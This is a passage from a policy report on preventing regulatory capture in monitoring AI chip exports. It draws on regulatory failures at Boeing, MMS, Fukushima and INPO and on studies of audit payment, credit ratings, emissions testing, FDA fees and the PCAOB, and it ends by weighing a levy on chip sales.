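Nvidia's role in Fleet Intelligence resembles Boeing's, because Nvidia's employees run the checks and know the product better than any official. Nvidia has more freedom in one respect, since the engineers who set its thresholds owe no legal duty to BIS, whereas Boeing's unit members owe one to the FAA. Such a duty might help, but it did not make Boeing's unit members speak up about MCAS. The analogy is weakest on how failures come to light, because two crashes less than five months apart exposed the fault in MCAS, while a faulty location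 estimate could go unnoticed for years. Repeating the FAA's comparison for chips would also be harder, since BIS inspectors would need access to data centres in other countries.

### An agency that earned money from the wells it inspected

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's income from their wells. It also issued drilling permits and inspected rigs. On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers. More than four million barrels of oil escaped into the sea.

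The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in January 2011, found that demand for revenue and pressure from industry had often pushed the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to put drilling ahead of safety. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the commission believed that MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation in 1982. The commission had no subpoena power and had to persuade the companies to cooperate.

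MMS also lacked expertise. Over the twenty years before the accident, its budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation stayed flat or fell while deepwater oil production grew rapidly. The agency wrote dozens of American Petroleum Institute (API) standards into its rules, but API was the oil industry's main lobbyist and opposed other rules that MMS wanted. The commission concluded that API's lobbying role compromised it as a "reliable standard-setter", according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*.

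In 1991 the US Minerals Management Service (MMS) considered requiring every offshore operator to keep a documented system for managing safety risks, including those from contractors. The American Petroleum Institute responded with a voluntary standard in 1993, and MMS waited to see whether companies would follow it. In 2009 MMS proposed to make four parts of such a system compulsory. BP wrote that September to oppose the proposal as too prescriptive and argued that voluntary programmes had been very successful. The Macondo well blew out seven months later. MMS's successor adopted a broader rule in September 2010, 19 years after MMS first considered one.

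The record shows that the industry opposed the rule and that the agency gave way. It is less clear how much harm the delay did. BP already had its own safety management system when the mistakes at Macondo happened, so an earlier rule might not have prevented the accident.

The industry also defeated a proposal to collect more data on offshore incidents. Companies complained about the cost, and the White House budget office agreed. As a result, no law required companies to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate, which the commission took as a sign that companies were underreporting injuries.

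In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that Minerals Management Service (MMS) inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from oil companies. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company, and found no violations. But these inspectors worked in a different district from the one that oversaw the Macondo well, so their conduct does not explain the blowout.

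The Interior Department broke up MMS in 2010 and 2011. One new bureau handled leasing, another enforced safety rules and a separate office collected the revenue. The oil spill commission wanted to go further and create a safety agency with its own statutory powers, a director appointed for a fixed term and a budget paid from industry fees. Inspection fees then came to about $10 million a year, or 3% of the regulator's budget, which implies a total of roughly

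$10 million ÷ 0.03 ≈ $330 million.

The commission had described in detail how the industry influenced its regulator, yet it wanted the industry to pay far more of the cost of regulation. It worried less about where the money came from than about giving safety officials a duty to raise revenue.

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum partly reversed this reform in an order dated 10 July 2026. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, merged the leasing and safety bureaus again but kept revenue collection separate. The department argued that the disaster resulted mainly from companies' mistakes, not from the way MMS was organised. It also noted that the stronger safety rules adopted since 2010 remained in force.

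The department's argument is partly right. The commission blamed the blowout on mistakes by BP, its cement contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean. It listed nine decisions at the well that increased the risk, and MMS had approved only one. But the commission also concluded that combining the agency's duties had made it more open to outside pressure. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that people who had investigated the old regulator warned of trouble for safety oversight.

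The offshore regulators also shrank to about 1,000 employees in 2026, from 1,500 under the previous administration, according to Saving Seafood (2026). The government proposed to cut the two bureaus by a further 20%, according to Rep. Huffman's office (*Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). In August the new agency proposed looser rules for Arctic drilling, including new terms for monitoring blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency (gCaptain, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). The agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was to leave for Halliburton in early September, according to two industry sources cited by the Washington Examiner (*Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for oilfield services firm Halliburton*). The proposal carried out an order from the president, and no public evidence connects it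 with Giacona's new job.

The US government's share of H200 sales to China gives it a similar financial interest in the industry it regulates, although BIS does not collect the money as MMS did. The defeat of the reporting rule is a closer parallel. A failed location check is the equivalent of a near miss, and the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department decide whether companies must report one. The companies' own losses are not comparable. BP paid tens of billions of dollars for the spill, so it had a strong interest in avoiding another one. A chip designer keeps the revenue from a diverted chip and is harmed only if someone discovers the diversion.

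### Fukushima and the regulator that asked companies for its reasons

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the guidelines for reactor design.

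Japan's parliament created the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which interviewed 1,167 people and reported in July 2012. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It also used the term "regulatory capture" and said that the regulators had depended on the power companies for expertise, which the companies had used to delay or soften new requirements, often through their trade association.

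Japan's handling of long power failures is the clearest example. Its guidelines stated that designers did not need to plan for a long loss of power, because engineers could expect to restore it quickly. After the United States adopted a stricter rule in 1988, a working group of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed the question. In 1992 officials asked power companies to draft reasons for leaving the guideline unchanged. The working group finished its report in 1993 and the guideline did not change. The public did not see the report until after the accident.

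According to Japan's parliamentary commission on the Fukushima Daiichi accident, the nuclear safety agency and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had both understood since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. In 2008 TEPCO's own staff calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, while the main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked for further study instead of building defences. TEPCO gave the agency the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

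These cases meet most of Carpenter and Moss's requirements. The regulators moved away from a safety standard that another country had adopted, and the companies, which wanted that result, supplied the text that justified it. The main doubt is about intention, because many officials and engineers seem to have sincerely believed that a severe accident could not happen in Japan, as Kwak's theory of cultural capture would predict.

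In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is not part of the economy ministry. The authority has shown some independence. In 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga plant. But a 2023 law gave decisions about how long reactors may operate back to the economy ministry. In January 2026 the authority halted its review of the Hamaoka plant after Chubu Electric Power disclosed that it might have selected earthquake data for the plant improperly. The authority had relied on the company's data, despite being more independent than its predecessors.

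BIS would repeat the Japanese mistake if it asked Nvidia to draft the reasons older chips needed no attestation. It made a milder version of that mistake in the Megaspeed case, when it relied on Nvidia's count of the customer's hardware. The two cases differ in how much the rest of the government challenges the regulator. The Japanese state had promoted nuclear power for decades, and few other ministries had both the knowledge and the motive to challenge the nuclear regulator. BIS does face such challenges, for example from the Treasury over Megaspeed.

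### An industry body that seems to work

The US nuclear industry is often cited as evidence that companies can police themselves. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, its power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They pay for it and sit on its board. Every US company that operates a nuclear power plant is a member. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch its crews at work and grade it.

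In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributed INPO's influence to executives' belief, after Three Mile Island, that one more serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power in the United States. Every company therefore had a financial interest in the safety of the weakest plant.

Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a repair that removes a 1% chance of an accident. The accident would cost the company itself $600 million and all the other operators together $6 billion. The expected benefit to the company is

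1% × $600 million = $6 million,

so it has no financial reason to make the repair. The benefit to the whole industry is

1% × $6.6 billion = $66 million,

so the other operators have good reason to press for it. These figures are invented, but they show why competitors might pay for strict inspectors.

The pressure comes mainly from other executives. INPO reports each plant's grade to the company's chief executive, and the heads of all the companies learn the grades at a private annual meeting. There, an executive whose plant is at the bottom has to face the people whose businesses that plant endangers. Insurance adds a financial penalty. The plants' owners jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, so they share the cost of one another's accidents. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and uses the grades to set premiums.

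INPO also relies on a government regulator that can shut down plants. INPO had warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a severe letter, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the NRC had acted.

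The average US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules in those years, and there is no American nuclear industry without INPO to compare against. In 2002, however, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, a problem that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time.

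Outsiders cannot check most of INPO's work, because it keeps its plant evaluations secret. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from a public interest group that had asked for them. Supporters of the secrecy argue that plant staff speak more openly when their words stay private. That may be true, but the secrecy also means that much of the evidence for INPO's success comes from INPO and its members.

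The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling recommended a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for oil companies and insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API). The industry instead founded its Center for Offshore Safety within API in 2011. The conditions that helped INPO are even weaker among chip companies than among oil companies.

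| Condition | US nuclear operators | AI chip companies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared loss of reputation | An accident at one plant could threaten every plant | A scandal at Nvidia could bring stricter rules for all, but could also send customers to AMD |
| Competition | Most operators were local monopolies when they founded INPO and could share technical information | Chip designers compete directly and guard their designs |
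| Peers | Dozens of companies, none of them dominant | One dominant seller, which few others could afford to criticise |
| Insurance | The owners share the cost of accidents | No insurer pays when a chip reaches a prohibited buyer |
| Government backup | The NRC has inspectors at every plant and can shut it | BIS can refuse licences, but has few people to inspect data centres abroad |

Cloud companies come somewhat closer to the nuclear model. If one Malaysian provider diverted chips, the US government might restrict exports to all Malaysian providers, so honest ones would have a reason to monitor the others. But they also compete for customers and would not want to show one another their sites.

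### Inquiries cannot show how often regulators fail

Because inquiries follow disasters, their reports make capture look more common than it is. An invented example shows how large the distortion can be.

Suppose a country has 200 arrangements in which an industry helps to monitor itself. Industry has captured 40 of them, and the other 160 work properly. Over twenty years, 25% of the captured arrangements and 5% of the others experience a disaster, because accidents can happen even under good regulators.

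| | Captured | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Chance of a disaster | 25% | 5% | |
| Disasters followed by an inquiry | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Capture would be present in 10 of the 18 inquiries (56%), although only 20% of all arrangements were captured. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because nobody knows the real figures. To calculate how often delegation fails, a researcher would need to count the arrangements that never produced a disaster. For example, Boeing's delegated staff also worked on the 787, which flew passengers for more than 13 years before its first fatal crash, although regulators grounded it in 2013 after battery failures.

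Selection also affects what investigators examine within an industry. Crews lost control of a well in 79 reported accidents in the Gulf of Mexico between 1996 and 2009. The regulator considered severity, complexity and the chance of a repeat when it decided which accidents a panel should investigate. A near miss that caused little harm was therefore less likely to get a full study, even if it had the same cause as a fatal accident. INPO's reputation has the opposite bias, because people looking for examples of successful self-regulation tend to choose bodies already famous for it.

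Hindsight is another difficulty, because investigators know the outcome and a worried email stands out to them among thousands of routine ones. TEPCO's managers had received lower estimates as well as the estimate of a 15.7-metre wave that looks decisive now. Inquiries are better at showing how influence worked in one case than at judging how obvious the danger was at the time.

For chips, the bias would be in the opposite direction. A crash or an oil spill is impossible to hide, while a server moved from Malaysia to China keeps working and injures no one in transit. If the public learned of only one failure in ten, the hypothetical country above would hold about two inquiries instead of 18, and its regulators would look much better than they were. The congressional questions to Nvidia in 2026 followed leaks and press reports about missing or diverted hardware. Without those leaks, BIS could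 have had the same weaknesses, and no committee would have had a reason to ask about them.

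## Experiments and statistical studies of who pays the monitor

Unlike official inquiries, experiments and statistical studies can cover both good and bad monitors, because researchers select monitors by how they are paid or chosen rather than by whether they failed. The best studies also compare each monitor's report with an independent measure of the truth. The studies cover factory pollution, corporate bonds, car exhausts, new medicines and company accounts, but none concerns AI chips.

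### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Under the usual client-pays system, a plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

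The scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably writing down readings they had never taken.

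The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. Each reformed plant had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew these checks would happen but not where or when.

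In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare reported and measured pollution in both groups.

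| Share of readings | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust in boiler smoke just below the legal limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust just below the limit, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants, falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported 93% of plants as meeting the dust limit, but the engineers found 59% of plants above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit because the auditors had made up many of the numbers. Duflo and colleagues considered two other explanations for the cluster. Plants might have cleaned up only as far as the law required, or industry might have captured the regulator and obtained a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. Either would have made the engineers' readings cluster just below the limit too, but they did not.

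The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points from a starting level of 28.8, or

23.4 ÷ 28.8 ≈ 81%.

Duflo and colleagues found that the same audit firms reported differently under the two systems. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both at once. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, over both years, it reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at reformed plants. The difference did not arise simply because more honest firms replaced less honest ones, which suggests that a regulator can get better reports from the auditors it already has.

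### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group increased the estimate. Capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

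The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The plants that cut their pollution were mainly the dirtiest ones, because they expected a serious penalty if their readings were reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. If BIS received honest reports of missing chips but rarely acted on them, chip buyers would likewise have little reason to change what they do.

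The reform also had no effect on plants that avoided audits altogether. In a typical year, about 30% of the plants in each group submitted no report because they disputed that the rule applied to them, had closed or preferred to risk a penalty. Paying auditors better would likewise not affect data centres that never enrol in a chip monitoring system.

### A package that nobody has taken apart

The Gujarat experiment tested all its changes together because the sample was too small to give each change its own group of plants. As a result, nobody knows how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, the higher pay or the repeat checks.

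When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, apparently because auditors became more careful. However, the researchers introduced accuracy pay at all the reformed plants at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump. They also found tentative evidence that audit firms were more accurate at plants under the usual system when engineers had recently checked the firms' work.

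Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and still made up the readings. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients. A randomly assigned auditor paid the old price could not have afforded to take the measurements. The argument is persuasive, but it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than on an experimental result.

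The Gujarat experiment shows that auditors can become much more honest when clients no longer choose or pay them and someone checks their work. Because it made these changes together, it does not prove that the monitored company should not pay the monitor. A chip regime that only moved auditors' fees into a central fund would be a different reform. The experiment also did not test whether companies that pay a levy find other ways to influence the people who spend it, because the central fund held money that the researchers had raised for the study, not a levy on the plants.

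The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who made the repeat checks might have begun to collude with the auditors. The researchers estimated the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but described the benefit estimate as tentative.

### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for these ratings, but in the early 1970s the main American agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. So for almost four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds.

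*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to study how payment affected the ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors still paid S&P, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Better bond quality overall cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

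The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, which implies a typical bond of

$51,000 ÷ 0.001 = $51 million.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or that had lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. That pattern makes it harder to attribute the whole change to S&P adopting a new method in 1974.

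Unlike the Gujarat study, this one has no repeat measurements. It uses Moody's ratings as a benchmark, and those could also be wrong, so S&P's ratings could have been too low before 1974 rather than too high afterwards. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports that reading. It found that after the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings predicted defaults more accurately and earlier than the ratings of agencies that investors paid. The proposed explanation is that a company shares more private information with an agency it has hired.

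Both studies found that ratings rose, but they reached different conclusions about whether investors lost out as a result. In chip monitoring, an auditor hired by a data centre might similarly see contracts and access logs that the operator would try to withhold from a government inspector. This possible advantage of client-pays monitoring is smaller where the law can compel the operator to hand over its records.

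Other payers have preferences too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants who rated companies biased their ratings towards what the paying investors wanted. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. The researchers called their evidence preliminary, but it is a useful warning about public funding, because an agency that has licensed a large chip shipment may not want an auditor to find that the chips have disappeared.

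### More competition between rating agencies

Politicians often recommend competition as a way to improve the quality of credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this idea by studying the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, they could check whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more where Fitch had gained more market share.

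The researchers used data from 1995 to 2006 and controlled for fixed differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year. A typical increase in Fitch's market share (one standard deviation, or 14 percentage points) was associated with a rise of 0.19 steps in the other agencies' ratings of companies, the equivalent of one company in five moving up a step. When the researchers compared each company only with itself over time and controlled for its finances, the effect fell to about one company in nine.

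Ratings also became worse at separating safe companies from risky ones. Where Fitch had a small market share, companies with a low, "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a higher, "investment-grade" rating. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a lot to lose from careless ratings, and new competitors reduce those profits. Issuers' search for the most lenient agency is a less likely cause in this market, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every US corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid.

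Later research has put the result in doubt. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) studied the same market with the same measure of competition. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for industry characteristics that the data do not record directly. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out such hidden causes, for example by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share alone, but the disagreement shows how much the answer depends on the statistical method.

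The identity of the new competitor may also matter. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share and lower ones after the smaller agency DBRS did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

Competition has improved accuracy in some related markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which stock analysts were more accurate when they faced more competitors. Big investors pay those analysts indirectly, and the analysts' forecasts prove right or wrong within months, whereas a bond rating may take ten or twenty years to test. A company's claim that its chips never left Malaysia could also stand for years before anyone disproved it.

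### Car owners who can go to another garage

Customers looking for a lenient monitor are easier to observe in vehicle inspections. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emission limits, and the car's owner chooses the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages, comparing pass rates at garages with many and few nearby competitors and allowing for differences between the cars.

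Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car had failed, which may explain their leniency. State rules limited what garages could charge, so they had little room to compete on price and could offer easy passes instead. New garages seemed to use leniency to establish themselves.

The data did not include a second, independent test of each car, so the researchers inferred leniency from unusually high pass rates. Garages in crowded areas may also differ from isolated ones in ways the records do not capture. But the dataset is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, and garages lost customers after failing cars, which fits the theory closely.

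The case for competition is weakest in markets like this one, where the buyer of an inspection does not want an accurate result. A car owner who needs only a certificate will look for a lenient garage, even if a careful one would be better at checking the brakes. Most data centre operators who bought a chip audit to satisfy BIS would be in the same position, although one with nothing to hide might pay more for an auditor whom officials trusted.

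### Drug fees and the deadlines that came with them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees for reviewing their products since 1992. The fees paid for many more reviewers and reduced a serious backlog. In return, the FDA promised to decide most applications by set deadlines. It renegotiates those promises with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees. This is levy-funded monitoring, but the companies that pay have a say in how fast the regulator works, which is a weakness that a simple levy would not have.

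In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether review deadlines led to hasty approvals. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of the company later withdrawing them for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the most serious type of warning label.

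Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these estimates are very uncertain, with a plausible range for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8 times. FDA officials objected that the dataset contained errors and reported that the association was no longer statistically significant when they used the agency's own records. The researchers corrected their data and maintained that a link remained. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues published a larger analysis that again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

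Even if the pattern is real, it does not show that the fees themselves biased reviewers. Drugs whose reviews run up to the deadline may be harder to judge, and so riskier whatever the timetable. A deadline could also cause the same haste at a taxpayer-funded agency. The more cautious conclusion is that conditions attached to industry money can matter as much as the money. BIS currently avoids this problem because the law bars it from charging for licence applications. But its backlog in 2025 resembled the one that led to the FDA's fees, and chip companies that offered to pay for faster licensing would probably also expect deadlines.

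### The regulator that inspects auditors

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to supervise the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. It decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects samples of the firms' work and can fine them. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory charge. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget.

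The law left companies paying their own auditors but added a levy-funded inspector to oversee those auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported a rule requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but that Congress did not adopt it.

The best evidence on whether PCAOB inspections work comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. For years some governments, including China's, would not let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in those countries with auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' accounting controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that after inspectors criticised an auditor's audits of accounting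 controls, the auditor became more willing to tell clients that their controls had failed.

These studies measure what auditors wrote. More warnings do not always mean better audits, since an auditor who fears an inspector may warn too often. Countries that exclude inspectors may also differ in other ways from those that admit them. Still, the findings agree with the evidence from Gujarat that auditors report more bad news when someone may check their work, even if the client still pays them.

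Repeat checks depend on secrecy, which the PCAOB failed to maintain. In 2015 a PCAOB inspector joined KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, and brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Staff still at the PCAOB passed on more lists over the next two years. KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, used the information to review the selected audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm reported the leak to the authorities in 2017, and prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million to settle this case and a separate one over staff cheating on training exams.

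The leak is a clear case of an industry undermining its monitor. It involved the movement of staff, which is a source of influence in Laffont and Tirole's theory. The levy played no visible part in it, and a taxpayer-funded inspector could also have changed jobs and taken the same list.

The PCAOB's recent history also shows that a levy does not protect a regulator from politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The PCAOB survived because the Senate parliamentarian found that the provision did not belong in a budget bill. Its chair left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman. Its 2026 budget was about $362 million, roughly 9% below the year before, even though the cut saved taxpayers nothing.

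### Choice, competition, levies and repeat checks

The strongest finding these studies share is that monitors report more favourably when the parties they monitor can choose and dismiss them. The Gujarat experiment supports this, and the behaviour of the New York garages fits it, although neither completely separates the effect of choice from other factors. S&P's higher ratings also fit if they reflected a wish to please issuers rather than better information. The results are consistent with the earlier worked example, in which an auditor whom the client cannot dismiss gains nothing from a false report.

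There is much less evidence about the source of the money. No study here compares a levy with a public budget while keeping everything else the same. The PCAOB's inspections seem to have improved audits despite industry funding, and any trouble at the FDA came from the deadlines. So there is little support for the view that a compulsory levy alone corrupts a regulator, but nobody has tested it properly.

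The bond studies have conflicting results on competition, but the garage study points clearly to harm. Competition seems riskiest when the buyer wants a passing result and errors take a long time to discover, as would be the case in many chip audits.

Repeat checks appear in both of the systems that produced more honest reports, but the arithmetic behind them has a catch. If a regulator rechecks 20% of reports at random, the chance that it rechecks at least one of an auditor's false reports is

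1 − 0.8ⁿ,

where n is the number of false reports.

| False reports by one auditor | Chance that the regulator rechecks at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

An auditor who lies routinely, as many did in Gujarat, will soon face a recheck, but one who files a single false report about a valuable shipment will probably escape. Smuggling may look more like the second case, so a chip authority could not simply copy the 20% recheck rate. It would need to recheck large or suspicious sites more often and choose the others at random.

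### What is different about AI chips

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms, so no single plant mattered much to an auditor. Random assignment could work similarly for auditors of data centres, since many companies operate them, but it would do much less for auditors of chip designers. If Nvidia is the main company to audit, every specialist in the field will still hope for other work from Nvidia, even if its auditor is chosen at random. A new auditor would also need months to learn a chip designer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such complex work, but these would give the auditor and the company more time to become friendly.

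The people under inspection would also try harder to hide. Gujarat's plants knew when auditors were coming and could have run their filters that day, but they couldn't move their chimneys. A smuggler can move chips out after inspectors leave, as one did in Malaysia. This makes repeat checks harder to carry out and to interpret. If an auditor counts 2,000 chips and an inspector finds 1,500 ten days later, the auditor may have lied, or someone may have moved 500 chips in between. A regime that cut the auditor's pay after every mismatch would sometimes punish honest auditors.

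Researchers could study bond ratings because the ratings, prices and defaults were all on record. In Becker and Milbourn's data, about 1% of 18,651 yearly company records were followed by a default within three years, or

18,651 × 1% ≈ 187 cases.

Nobody outside government has a comparable list of confirmed chip diversions to check audit reports against, because of commercial secrecy and classified evidence. If chip auditors were as unreliable as Gujarat's, outsiders might never have the data to show it.

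Checking chips would also cost far more than checking pollution did in Gujarat, where the travel, sampling and laboratory tests for a full year's audit came to about 26,000 rupees, or roughly $520. An inspector counting chips in Malaysia needs a flight, access to a secure building and the cooperation of the operator and perhaps the Malaysian government. Timed signals would be cheaper, but they locate a chip only roughly and depend on keys that its designer controls. Chips are easier to check in one respect, because each has its own serial number and is either in the building or not, while pollution varies so much from hour to hour that a single high reading proves little.

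Access to foreign sites may be easier to get than it looks. China refused to let the PCAOB inspect its audit firms for more than a decade. After a 2020 US law put Chinese companies at risk of removal from American stock markets, the PCAOB completed its first full inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong in 2022. The United States has similar leverage over countries that want American chips. But the Chinese companies had chosen to list in New York, while a smuggler's shell company has no reputation to protect and can close before inspectors are allowed into the country.

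This evidence applies least to vendor-run monitoring. The Gujarat auditors and the rating agencies were separate from the factories and bond issuers they assessed, whereas Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has no separate auditor whom a regulator could assign at random or pay from another source. Only the results on repeat checks apply fairly directly, because an inspector can compare Nvidia's reports with the chips in a building, as the engineers in Gujarat compared the auditors' reports with the factories' smoke.

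## Ways to fund and check a chip monitoring regime

A chip monitoring regime would need several safeguards against capture, because most address only one kind of influence each. Secure funding does not stop an inspector from hoping for a job at Nvidia, and an honest inspector can still rely on false data.

### A levy on chip sales

Under a levy, Congress would set the monitoring budget several years in advance and divide the cost among chip designers according to their size. If the law fixed only a percentage of sales, the budget would fall whenever sales did, and officials would have a reason to want more sales.

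Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $89 billion for the quarter to July 2026. A levy of 0.1% would have raised

0.001 × $89 billion = $89 million

in that quarter, or $356 million over a year at the same rate of sales. BIS's entire budget for fiscal 2026 was $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. A tiny charge on one company would therefore bring in about one and a half times what the agency spends on everything it does. BIS has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, and a levy that covered only the increase of $215 million would need a rate of about 0.06%.

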